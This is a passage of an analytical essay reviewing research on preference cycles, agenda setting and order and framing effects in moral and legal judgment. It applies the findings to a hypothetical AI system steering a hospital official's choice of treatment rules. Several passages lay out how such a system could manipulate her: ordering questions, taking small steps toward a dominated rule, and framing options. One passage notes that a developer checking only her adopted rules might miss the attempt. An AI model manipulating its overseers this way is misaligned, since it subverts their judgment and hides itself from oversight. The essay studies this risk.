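One of Riker's best-known examples is a 1956 bill to fund school construction. The US House of Representatives adopted an amendment, named after Representative Adam Clayton Powell, that denied the money to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. In Riker's account, some opponents of federal school aid voted for the amendment because they expected it to turn southern supporters against the bill.

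| Comparison | Result | Did the House vote on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amended bill or original bill | Amended bill | Yes |
| Amended bill or no bill | No bill | Yes |
| Original bill or no bill | Original bill, according to Riker | No |

The cycle depends on the last row. If the original bill would also have failed, having no bill was the Condorcet winner, and the amendment did not change the outcome.

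In *Democracy Defended* (2004), Gerry Mackie challenges Riker's examples one by one. In the chapter *Assuming irrational actors*, he disputes Riker's interpretation of the school bill, pointing out that Riker gave two versions of the story and that Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers later gave a third. Another chapter, *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, covers the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 amendment that would have banned slavery in land taken from Mexico. President Polk had asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the land, and Riker claimed that the politics of the amendment showed two cases of disequilibrium. In *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, Mackie examines the remaining examples of cycles he could find in the political science literature and rejects those that Riker gave.

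Other scholars have reached similar conclusions without examining individual cases. Grofman, who also worked on the limits of agenda control, argued that there are many reasons to expect majority rule to produce stable outcomes, and that we do observe them.

Critics have given Mackie more credit for his history than for his theory. *Can Populism Be Defended* calls his *Democracy Defended* a powerful indictment of how scholars repeated poorly supported claims that suited prevailing opinion, but finds it less convincing on why Riker's theory might be wrong. Hinich (2005), reviewing the same book, thought its treatment of social choice theory too argumentative. Ingham (2013) describes the main reply to Riker, which Mackie developed in the most detail, as a challenge to a factual premise. If Mackie is right about every case, the theorems still hold, but he has removed much of the evidence that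 their conditions occur in legislatures.

That evidence would be hard to find even if cycles were fairly common. A legislature rarely votes on all three pairs of options, and without the third vote historians cannot confirm that a cycle existed. So although Mackie's objections show that Riker's cases are weak evidence of frequent cycles, the lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that cycles are rare. Researchers studying a human overseer can ask her directly about the third pair.

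Even if cycles are rare in Congress, that is weak evidence that they are rare in one official's decisions, because three conflicting values are less likely than hundreds of voters to produce a compromise that is hard to beat. The method used at the flying club could also still work without a cycle, since it worked there against a majority favorite.

### From paid committees to one undecided person

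Hersch and Houser describe two assumptions behind the committee experiments, both reasonable for the experiments' purpose. The first is that an institution works the same way wherever people's preferences come from, as long as those preferences don't change. The second is that it works the same way whatever the options are. If both hold, a committee choosing among letters on a blackboard for money can represent one choosing aircraft, or perhaps one choosing rules for a hospital.

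The first assumption is the harder one to apply to the official. Members of a paid committee can see from a payoff table which option is best for them, but the official has no such table and doesn't know how to make one. By assigning payoffs, the experimenters gave every member a clear ranking, so the experiments can't show whether the official would give cyclic answers, have gaps in her preferences, or change her mind when the wording changed.

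The second assumption may fail too. Someone who stands to lose a few dollars has little reason to examine an agenda closely, while an official allocating a scarce treatment might insist on seeing every rule side by side. Or she might find the decision so unpleasant that she welcomes a series of small questions. We can't tell from the payoff experiments which is more likely.

The experiments are more informative about how people respond to the form of a decision. Most members of Levine and Plott's committees knew exactly what they wanted and had a financial reason to get it, yet three of the four committees still chose the outcome the agenda was designed to produce. Having unsettled values would not make it easier to foresee where a series of questions was leading. The official would have to predict her own later answers, which are less certain than those of someone with a payoff table.

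That uncertainty also makes her harder to steer, because the system has to predict the same answers and would gain an advantage only if it could predict them better than she could. Levine and Plott had this advantage in the laboratory because they had set the payoffs. To find out whether anyone could have it over a person with conflicting values, researchers have to let people answer from their own values and see how regular the answers are.

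## Experiments on whether people's preferences form cycles

Researchers test whether an individual's preferences form a cycle by asking the person to compare options two at a time. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, had 62 college students compare three imaginary marriage partners.

The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beats one of the others on two of the three qualities, as the hospital's rules A, B and C do. Seventeen students had the cyclic preferences that would result from always preferring the partner who is better on more qualities, and none had the opposite cycle.

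More than a quarter of the students gave the same cycle, but each answered only once. In all, 39 preferred the first partner to the second, 57 the second to the third, and 33 the third to the first. If every student had answered each question at random with those odds, about 19 would have given that cycle. To tell a cyclic preference from a run of uncertain answers, an experimenter has to ask the same person the same questions many times.

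### Cycles built from small differences

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles that people would repeat. By his count, seven earlier studies, including May's, had found no significant cycles. He thought experimenters had failed partly because they had no theory for choosing which options to offer. His theory was that people ignore small differences on one attribute and choose based on another.

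Amos Tversky made five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by one twenty-fourth. Participants saw the odds only as the black part of a disc. Someone who ignores such a small difference in odds will always choose the neighboring gamble with the larger prize. But the difference in odds between the first and last gambles is easy to see, so the same person may choose the last one for its better odds, which completes a cycle.

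Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers suggested a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, they compared every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cycles statistically significant. The first participant chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time.

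In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might be slightly unreliable. He used 45 comparisons to estimate how large a gap in ability each student would act on. About two weeks later, the 15 students who fitted the theory saw new applicants, whose ability scores were spaced according to those estimates. When two applicants were next to each other in ability, the students chose the slightly less able one, who was better in other ways, 78% of the time. Between the most and least able applicants, they chose the more able one 43 times out of 45.

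None of the participants realized that their choices were cyclic, and some asked to see the record. When shown the cycle, one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

The hospital official could fall into this kind of cycle with only two values. Suppose the system proposes a series of changes that each give patients more time to consent but lead to one or two more deaths a year. She might accept each change and still prefer the original rule to the final one. Tversky gives a similar example of a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 car and agrees to one small extra after another. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and would rather have the plain one. Refusing large changes would not protect either of them, although it blocks most of the route in McKelvey's theorem.

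Tversky also proved that cycles can arise even when people don't ignore small differences. Suppose someone compares two options value by value and adds up the advantages on each side. With three or more values, her preferences are free of cycles only if she counts every difference in proportion to its size. If she gives a gap of ten lives more than twice the importance of a gap of five, her preferences will form a cycle among some possible options, though perhaps not among those she actually faces.

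He expected people to compare this way more often when they see information one attribute at a time than one whole option at a time. He based this on how people simplify hard comparisons and did not test it. If he was right, a system could make cycles more likely by presenting the rules in a table with a row for each value.

Tversky's experiments tested whether reliable cycles can occur, so the share of people who showed them doesn't indicate how common they are. The results also depended heavily on the choice of options. Of 36 other students, 13 passed the preliminary test with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps in the odds. Tversky thought that ignoring small differences usually serves people well, because they can assume "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". An agenda-setter who can invent options could design them to take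 advantage of those methods.

### Changing one's mind without going in circles

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the statistical problem with a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days. Offered two places to meet her student, she always picks the closer one. Over a term, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences look cyclic, but on any given day she ranks the three places consistently by distance.

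Switching between rankings can't make the percentages for the three verdicts in a cycle add up to more than 200%, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the verdicts. The professor's percentages add up to exactly 200%. For Tversky's first participant, the figures for the first, third and fifth gambles were 70%, 60% and 85%, which add up to 215%. But with only 20 answers per pair, someone whose true total was 200% could easily produce 215% by chance.

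Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits of this kind together and found that only one of Tversky's eight participants exceeded them significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated prizes and two more sets of gambles, and again found one participant who exceeded the limits significantly. They also examined 107 sets of group data from earlier experiments, including May's. Twelve sets exceeded the limits, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce.

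The test can miss some cycles. If someone held a cyclic preference half the time, and the other half held a ranking that agreed with it on only one pair, their total would also be 200%. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture including cycles might fit the same data.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, objected to another of the method's assumptions, that each answer is an independent draw from preferences that stay the same throughout the experiment. They found that most participants violated this assumption, many apparently because their preferences drifted during a long study. They therefore examined each person's pattern of answers within each block of questions as well as the overall percentages.

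Birnbaum and Bahra's gambles varied in the chance of winning, the better prize and the worse prize, and each set held one of the three fixed. The theory predicts that a person who ignores a gap of four percentage points in the chance of winning in one set will also ignore it in another. Only one of 136 people showed cycles in two sets that the theory could link, and that person violated another of its predictions. Very few showed systematic cycles even in a single set. Birnbaum and Bahra disagreed with Regenwetter and colleagues about how to test for cycles, but they too found that cycles were rare.

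Whether an apparent cycle is real matters less to an agenda-setter than to a psychologist, because an agenda-setter can also exploit rankings that change from day to day. Suppose the official, like the professor, ranks the rules A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. If the system asks both its questions on the same day, she ends up with that day's favorite, whatever the order. If it asks them on separate, unrelated days, the rule it saves for last wins 56% of the time and each of the others wins 22%.

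Random choice also favors the last option. An official who tossed a coin at every question would have a 50% chance of adopting the rule introduced last, because that rule has to win only one toss and the others have to win two. No system could rely on this effect with a single official, but it would show in the totals across many officials.

### The case for genuine cycles

The economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden designed lotteries to produce cycles in one direction. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* (Schmidt and Stolpe, 2011) describes one of these experiments, in which 28 people's choices formed the predicted cycle and one person's formed the opposite cycle. The usual argument is that random errors would produce both cycles about equally often, so an imbalance must reflect real preferences.

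Schmidt and Stolpe explain how errors can also make one cycle more common than the other. In a later experiment by Starmer and Sugden, ten of the 90 participants gave one cycle and three gave the other. But 59 gave consistent answers that a single error would have turned into the more common cycle, and 18 gave consistent answers that a single error would have turned into the rarer one. If everyone were equally likely to make an error, errors alone would make the first cycle about three times as common as the second, as observed. An imbalance of 28 to 1 is harder to explain by errors. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the earlier experiments and could explain the answers as consistent preferences plus errors, but Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this required assuming error rates above 25%.

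In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported cycles that the 200% limit could not explain. Michael Birnbaum replied that changing preferences and occasional errors could together account for them.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to use response times to tell real cycles from noise. People tend to answer more slowly, and make more mistakes, when two options seem almost equally good, so mistakes should be concentrated among the slow answers. They proved that a person prefers X to Y if, for every time limit, at least as many of the answers given within it are for X as for Y. The proof allows for almost any kind of noise, provided it averages out to zero and stronger preferences produce faster answers. If three preferences established in this way form a cycle, noise around a consistent ranking cannot explain it.

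A method that uses answer times to distinguish real preferences from noise was applied to two earlier experiments with lotteries. One participant chose lottery A over B 65% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, and the answer times confirmed all three preferences. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%. For one of those pairs, the quicker answers did not consistently favor the lottery chosen more often, so the cycle might have been noise.

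The method could not establish every preference. In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, an average of 19% of the groups of lotteries for which it did formed cycles, and the figures for individuals ranged from 2% to 40%. In the second, which had 30 participants, the average was 14%, and at least half the participants had some confirmed cycles.

These results are hard to compare with Birnbaum and Bahra's one person in 136, because the results come from counting groups of lotteries rather than people. One inconsistent preference can create many cycles. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, someone ranks 102 options consistently except that they prefer the lowest to the highest, which produces 100 cycles of three. A person who departs from a ranking on only a few pairs could therefore have cycles in a substantial share of the groups.

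The two sides also require different evidence for a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues assume consistent rankings until the data significantly contradict that assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count a cycle once the observed answers and times meet their condition. Their theorem, however, concerns a person's true frequencies. The 60% in the confirmed cycle is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin comes up heads at least that often about a quarter of the time, so some of the 14% and 19% may be due to chance. On the other hand, some of the people who passed the 200% test may have had cycles too weak for it to detect.

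The most common cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found also consisted of small steps that people would not accept as one large step. Participants repeatedly accepted slightly smaller prizes for slightly better odds, then returned to the start by accepting much worse odds for a much larger prize. Tversky's participants cycled in the opposite direction, choosing a larger prize at each small step. A system that used small steps would need information about which direction a particular person tends to go.

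### Health and moral choices

The experiment closest to an official's choice of a hospital's rule is Schmidt and Stolpe's, in which 98 economics students compared imaginary health prospects rather than lottery tickets. The prospects differed in three ways, and always choosing the one that was better in more of those ways would produce a cycle.

| Prospect | Chance of immediate death | Further years of life if the person survives | Days with migraine each week |
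|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| Q | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| R | 13% | 30 | 2 |

Q is better than P on years and migraine, R is better than Q on survival and years, and P is better than R on survival and migraine. Someone who counts the attributes on which each prospect is better would therefore choose Q over P, R over Q, and P over R. Six students gave cyclic answers, but only one of them gave this predicted cycle. With a second set of prospects, eight gave cyclic answers, two of which matched the predicted cycle. Schmidt and Stolpe had adjusted the prospects beforehand so that mistakes would produce each of the two possible cycles about equally often.

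May's students gave the predicted cycle far more often, perhaps because he described the partners in words. People can't easily say how much better "very intelligent" is than "intelligent", so a natural way to decide is to count the points in each partner's favor. A one-in-three chance of immediate death is hard to treat as just one point against a prospect. If that is the reason, an official who sees how many patients will die under each rule is less likely to have a cycle than one who reads only that a rule is "better for survival". Other differences between the experiments could matter too, and cycles can be rare even in the choice of partners. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people repeatedly compared potential romantic partners, and individuals seldom showed cycles.

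Direct tests for cycles in moral dilemmas seem scarce. The most informative related study, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022), tested whether people weigh conflicting moral values consistently. Its 1,745 participants considered a dilemma about a country that is certain to win a war. Bombing civilians would end the war sooner and save more soldiers than the number of civilians killed. In one version, 6 million soldiers die without bombing, and killing 4 million civilians saves almost all the soldiers. Participants could choose either extreme or, in most scenarios, an option in between.

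Each person judged 21 scenarios that varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed. They then judged the same 21 after a change in the story, such as the soldiers having volunteered. The researchers looked for contradictions, meaning choices that no single ranking of the outcomes can explain. For example, someone might pick one outcome when a second is available, and later pick the second when the first is available. The researchers also looked for contradictions that appear only through a chain of several choices. A person's choices could contain up to 152 contradictions.

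| Who made the choices | Share with no contradictions | Typical (median) number |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose at least one compromise | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people choosing at random | About 0% | 61 |
| Simulated people who matched the average response to the numbers but otherwise chose at random | About 0% | 45 |

These figures are for the version in which neither the soldiers nor the civilians wanted the war. In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants never contradicted themselves. People who always picked the same extreme could not contradict themselves, so those who compromised are the better test. Only 39% of simulated people who were consistent except for one random slip had no contradictions, and the participants who compromised did better than that.

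The psychologist Joshua Greene disputed what the results imply about his theory that emotion and reasoning compete in moral judgment. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that his theory might allow compromises but could not explain why the compromises were so consistent. They disagree about how the mind reaches these judgments, which does little to weaken the evidence that the judgments are consistent.

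Most of these people behaved as if they had weights for the two values, at least while they were answering. In a model fitted to the average answers, civilians got 61% of the weight when nobody wanted the war and 80% when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues think that the mind works out such weights for each situation and then discards them. If so, an official could be consistent throughout one sitting and still weigh her values differently a week later.

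The war dilemma also made it easier to choose consistently. Both values could be measured in lives, whereas the official has to compare lives with consent. There were only two values, and economists have known since the 1950s that with two goods and a constant rate of exchange, if no two of a person's choices contradict each other, her choices can't form a longer cycle. A cycle like the official's, in which no two answers contradict each other, was therefore unlikely to appear. Participants also saw all the available outcomes together, which an agenda of paired questions prevents.

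### Whether an agenda-setter has to find the cycle

Cycles can be rare in any one set of comparisons and still affect many people. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives two at a time and said which was more important, or that they were equal. The average rate of inconsistency was 4%, but about 40% of the students gave at least one inconsistent set of answers. Some of these inconsistencies may have been slips, and others involved ties, which makes them less useful to an agenda-setter than full cycles. Still, a person with few cycles has many chances to encounter one if she makes many decisions.

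If the official chooses sincerely among three rules, the system can put the rule it favors last without checking whether her preferences form a cycle. This order gets that rule chosen whichever way a cycle runs, and it makes no difference if she has a consistent ranking. Compared with a random order, it would change the outcome in two-thirds of the decisions that contain a cycle. That would be about one decision in 200 if one in 136 contained a cycle, and one in ten if 15% did.

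To lead her to rule D, which is worse than B on every value, the system needs much more knowledge, because it has to predict each of her answers. The cycle also has to include her best option. Otherwise, she will keep that option once it comes up.

If the system looked for such a cycle by asking the official about every pair, she might also notice the contradiction and revise her choices. Tversky cites evidence that people tend to do this when shown their own cycles. The system would do better to learn from her earlier decisions, as Tversky did when he used one session to design the options for the next.

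An AI system that looked for preference cycles to exploit would make many mistakes if cycles were rare. Suppose it correctly classified 90% of decisions with a usable cycle and 90% of those without. If one decision in 136 contained a usable cycle, about 15 of every 16 decisions it flagged would be false alarms. If 15% of decisions contained one, about four in ten flagged decisions would be false alarms. When the system is trying to lead an official to adopt rule D, a false alarm usually means that she stops at a rule she prefers to D, so a developer who checked only the rules she adopted might never notice the attempt.

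## Experiments on order and framing in moral judgment

If the order of a system's questions could change the official's verdicts, the system would not need to find a cycle. Psychologists have tested for this effect mainly with the "trolley problem", in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path. In both cases, one person dies instead of five, but people usually approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing.

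In the usual experiment, everyone judges both cases, and only the order varies. Petrinovich and O'Neill ran early versions in 1996. When the switch case came first, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5. When it followed two cases about killing a healthy person to save five patients, the average was 1.5. The two medical cases were rated almost the same in either order. Petrinovich and O'Neill's own test found no significant order effect in this experiment, but when Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel reanalyzed the ratings for the switch case in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2012), the difference was significant.

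Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found a similar pattern in 2008. Among people who judged the trolley case first, 94% accepted diverting the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had just judged the footbridge case. About 47% accepted pushing someone off the footbridge, whichever case came first.

Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that the effect would be stronger if the cases changed gradually. They put three cases between the footbridge and the switch, including one in which the person falls through a trapdoor, so that each case closely resembled the one before. Fifty people judged all five cases, 25 in each order.

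| Order | Agreed with diverting the trolley | Agreed with pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Switch case first, footbridge last | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Footbridge case first, switch last | 8 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The order of the cases reversed the majority verdict on the switch case. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three had come to approve by the time they reached the switch. Eleven of the 17 who began by approving of the switch later rejected the push. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps gave people no obvious point at which to change their answer, but they did not test a version with larger steps for comparison. The sample of 50 people is also too small for a precise estimate.

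A system could try the same thing at the hospital. Before asking the official about rule A, which gives the treatment to the patients most likely to survive with it, the system could ask whether the hospital should take the treatment from a patient already receiving it and give it to someone with a better chance. She would probably say no. She might then reject rule A as well, because it also sacrifices the sickest patients to save more lives. This would not require a cycle, and every statement the system made could be true.

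### Professional philosophers

Years of thinking about a dilemma may not protect people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The order of the cases had effects of similar size in all three groups.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to find conditions under which philosophers would do better. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version with a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

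| Action | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping someone through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing someone off the bridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, participants judged diverting the trolley to be somewhat good when that case came first and slightly bad when it came second. Order shifted judgments of diverting by about 0.6 standard deviations and judgments of pushing by about 0.2. It affected philosophers about as much as other participants.

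Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well or considered themselves experts on it.

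The order of cases may also affect whether people endorse general principles, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2012 experiment, philosophers judged several cases and then considered the principle that it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Of those who had first seen cases where the death was a side effect, 62% endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who had seen the other cases first. In the 2015 experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be chance. If the earlier result holds in some settings, an official who tried to settle her value conflict by deriving a rule from examples could reach a different rule depending on which examples she saw first.

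### Why the harsher case has more influence

Judging the footbridge case first changes people's view of the switch case much more than the reverse. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel they need a reason to forbid something but not to permit it. Someone who refuses to push may settle on a rule such as "never kill an innocent person" and apply it to the switch case. Someone who approves of flipping the switch has less need for a rule, so has none to apply to the footbridge case. Lanteri and colleagues propose instead that pushing someone provokes a strong emotion, which keeps that verdict steady and carries over to the next case.

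Another explanation is that the switch case is more ambiguous than the footbridge case, an idea that *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) attributes to Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014). In the switch case, the trolley might stop on the side track before it kills anyone, but in the footbridge case, nobody can save the five without killing the person pushed. On this account, reading the footbridge case first can change how people see the switch case, but the footbridge case is clear whatever precedes it.

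The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell see order effects as a sign of good reasoning. They argue that people notice that the two cases are alike, dislike being inconsistent, and revise one of their verdicts. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that Kumar and Campbell offer no direct evidence for this explanation and that several others compete with it. Even if Kumar and Campbell's explanation is right, the final verdict would still depend on the agenda. The cases are equally alike in either order, so their likeness may be a reason to treat them the same way, but it isn't a reason to approve of both rather than reject both.

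### The same deaths in different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. Participants chose between two government programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain program. When Tversky and Kahneman instead said that 400 people would die under the certain program, and reworded the gamble to match, only 22% chose the certain program.

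Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to philosophers and other academics. When the first problem they saw described people as saved, 32% of the philosophers and 43% of the other academics chose the gamble. When it described people as dying, 79% of the philosophers and 83% of the others chose it.

These choices would be sensible if the two wordings gave people different information. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On this reading, the certain program is better in the first description than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Philosophers who knew about framing effects should have realized that the numbers were exact, but the wording affected them just as much. Each participant also saw a second problem with the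 opposite wording, and the choices in that problem were closer to an even split. If this reading explained the choices, the wording should have had the same effect in both problems.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral choice. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. An effect of that size would change an even split under one description to about 70 to 30 under the other.

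That average is probably too high. Small experiments with weak effects were missing from the published results, and a suspicious number of results only just reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates of the missing results, the average fell to 0.22, which would turn an even split into about 60 to 40.

The size of the effect also varied considerably between experiments. It was somewhat larger for the original disease problem than for other scenarios, but McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other people, or between choices that did and did not involve deaths. The effect seems secure. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) contrasts research on framing, which still looks solid, with research on priming, where attempts to repeat well-known results have failed badly.

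### How many people change their verdict

An average rating can move without many people changing their minds. If everyone rated diverting the trolley half a point worse on a seven-point scale, those who strongly approved would still approve. Rehren and Blunden point out that the effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment was half a point, which they think is too small to explain large changes in moral belief. A system trying to get the official's signature has to change her verdict, and a half-point shift in her rating might not do that.

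Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate how often order and wording change people's moral verdicts. In one of the experiments she used, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. They rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton subtracted one figure from the other and concluded that the order determined 22% of the verdicts and that the other 78% would have been the same either way. Across the significant order and wording effects in her survey, an average of about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same.

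She was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. She thinks 80% reliability is probably enough to justify a belief until someone finds a reason to doubt it. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable, because researchers tend to study unusual dilemmas on which few people have strong views.

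McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to the subtraction because it gives the net change between two groups, and some individuals may move in the opposite direction. The results of the car experiment fit either column of the table below, or anything in between.

| Out of every 100 people | If as few as possible change | If as many as possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Say lying to the friend is worse in either order | 66 | 54 |
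| Say so only if the stranger comes first | 22 | 34 |
| Say so only if the friend comes first | 0 | 12 |
| Never say so | 12 | 0 |
| **Total who change with the order** | **22** | **46** |

Demaree-Cotton's 22% is therefore the lowest figure that fits the results. To find the true figure, researchers have to observe the same people under both arrangements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this argument in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and report such an experiment on four types of framing effect. In these experiments, however, people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

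Other critics accept that most verdicts survive reframing but deny that this is enough. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when they do not abandon it. That could matter to the official, because a weaker objection to rule A might not survive the next argument for the rule. Joshua May defended moral beliefs by arguing that framing affects only a minority of judgments, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputes May's estimates and argues that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if those estimates were correct.

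Even when moral judgments are reliable enough to justify belief, whoever chooses the order of questions can still influence many decisions. Suppose one order raises approval of a rule by 20 percentage points over the opposite order. A system that always used the more favorable order would get about 100 more approvals per 1,000 decisions than one that chose the order at random. The effect on real decisions may well be smaller, since Demaree-Cotton's average leaves out the experiments that found no significant effect.

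Demaree-Cotton also points out that average rates don't show how susceptibility is distributed. A 20% rate could mean that everyone's verdict depends on the presentation one time in five, or that a fifth of people are always affected and the rest never are. In the second case, most officials would be safe from this manipulation, but a system could have almost complete control over a few. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between, and that people are susceptible to some kinds of framing but not others.

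### One option or two

Arranging a choice also includes deciding whether people judge an option alone or beside its alternative. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016) gave each of 299 people one trolley dilemma. Some read the usual description and answered yes or no to whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five. The others also read what would happen if they did nothing, then chose whether it was more appropriate to sacrifice one worker to save five or to sacrifice five to save one.

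| How the one person would die | Chose to save the five when asked about one option | Chose to save the five when shown both |
|---|---|---|
| Someone operates a switch | 35 of 77 (45%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Someone pushes the person | 8 of 83 (10%) | 53 of 69 (77%) |

These differences are far larger than the average framing effect, but seeing the options together may not explain all of them. The second group had more information, and the wording of its question made doing nothing sound like deliberately sacrificing five people. The two groups also answered different questions. Someone who believes that pushing is inappropriate but that letting five people die is even worse would be consistent in answering no to the first question and choosing the push in the second.

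This last possibility matters for oversight even though it involves no inconsistency. An AI system can ask the official to approve rule A or to choose between A and B. If she finds every rule objectionable, she may reject A on its own but choose it over B. The system could therefore favor A by showing her both rules, or favor the current rule by asking her to approve A alone. Coding agents already ask their users both kinds of question.

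The order in which people see two similar cases can also change whether they think the cases differ morally. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, 24% of participants gave the switch and the push the same rating when the switch came first, but 45% did when the push came first. The instructions to reflect made people less likely overall to rate the two cases in a pair the same, but did not reduce the effect of order.

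### Legal decisions

Trolley problems are artificial, and Rehren and Blunden note that many psychologists warn against generalizing from them. Troop and Lagnado (2025) used more realistic cases in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 1,023 people acted as judges or jurors.

In the first study's scenario, a patient wanted to end his life in the hospital so that doctors could give his organs to two people who would otherwise die. Participants decided whether a court should allow it. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other.

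| Patient's condition | Granted when decided first | Granted when decided second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 61 of 98 (62%) | 39 of 101 (39%) |
| Depression | 21 of 101 (21%) | 9 of 98 (9%) |

As in the trolley experiments, the harsher verdict carried over to the other case. Most people granted the first patient's request when they considered it first, but most refused it after considering the second patient's. The decisions on depression did not become more favourable and, if anything, became harsher.

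Troop and Lagnado then found the opposite effect, in which an earlier case made a later one look worse by contrast instead of pulling the two verdicts together. Their second and third studies used cases in which starving sailors on a lifeboat kill and eat a crew member. In the milder version, the crew draws lots, the captain loses, and he allows the others to kill him. In the harsher version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice in his sleep. When people judged only the harsher version, 72 of 102 voted to convict, compared with 90 of 98 when they had judged the milder version first.

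Troop and Lagnado also tested whether the milder case had its effect by reminding people of a relevant fact, that the sailors could have drawn lots. When a prosecutor pointed this out to a third group, 75 of 100 voted to convict, not significantly more than in the group that judged the harsher case alone. That statement was brief and deliberately neutral, so in their last study the prosecutor told a more vivid story about the whaling ship Essex, whose starving survivors drew lots to decide whom to kill. This did not reproduce the effect either. The effect therefore seems to have come from judging the milder case and not just from learning that the sailors could have drawn lots.

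An agenda-setter's task is harder because both kinds of effect occur. A system that showed an official a shocking proposal before rule A might make A look equally bad or moderate by comparison. Without first testing the two cases on similar people, the system could easily push the official in the opposite direction from the one intended.

People may not notice that the order of cases has influenced them. In the second study, 61% of participants said that the first case had not affected their decision on the second. Some of them were no doubt right, because the order does not change everyone's verdict. 88% also said that each case should be decided on its own merits, so few would have approved of the order influencing them.

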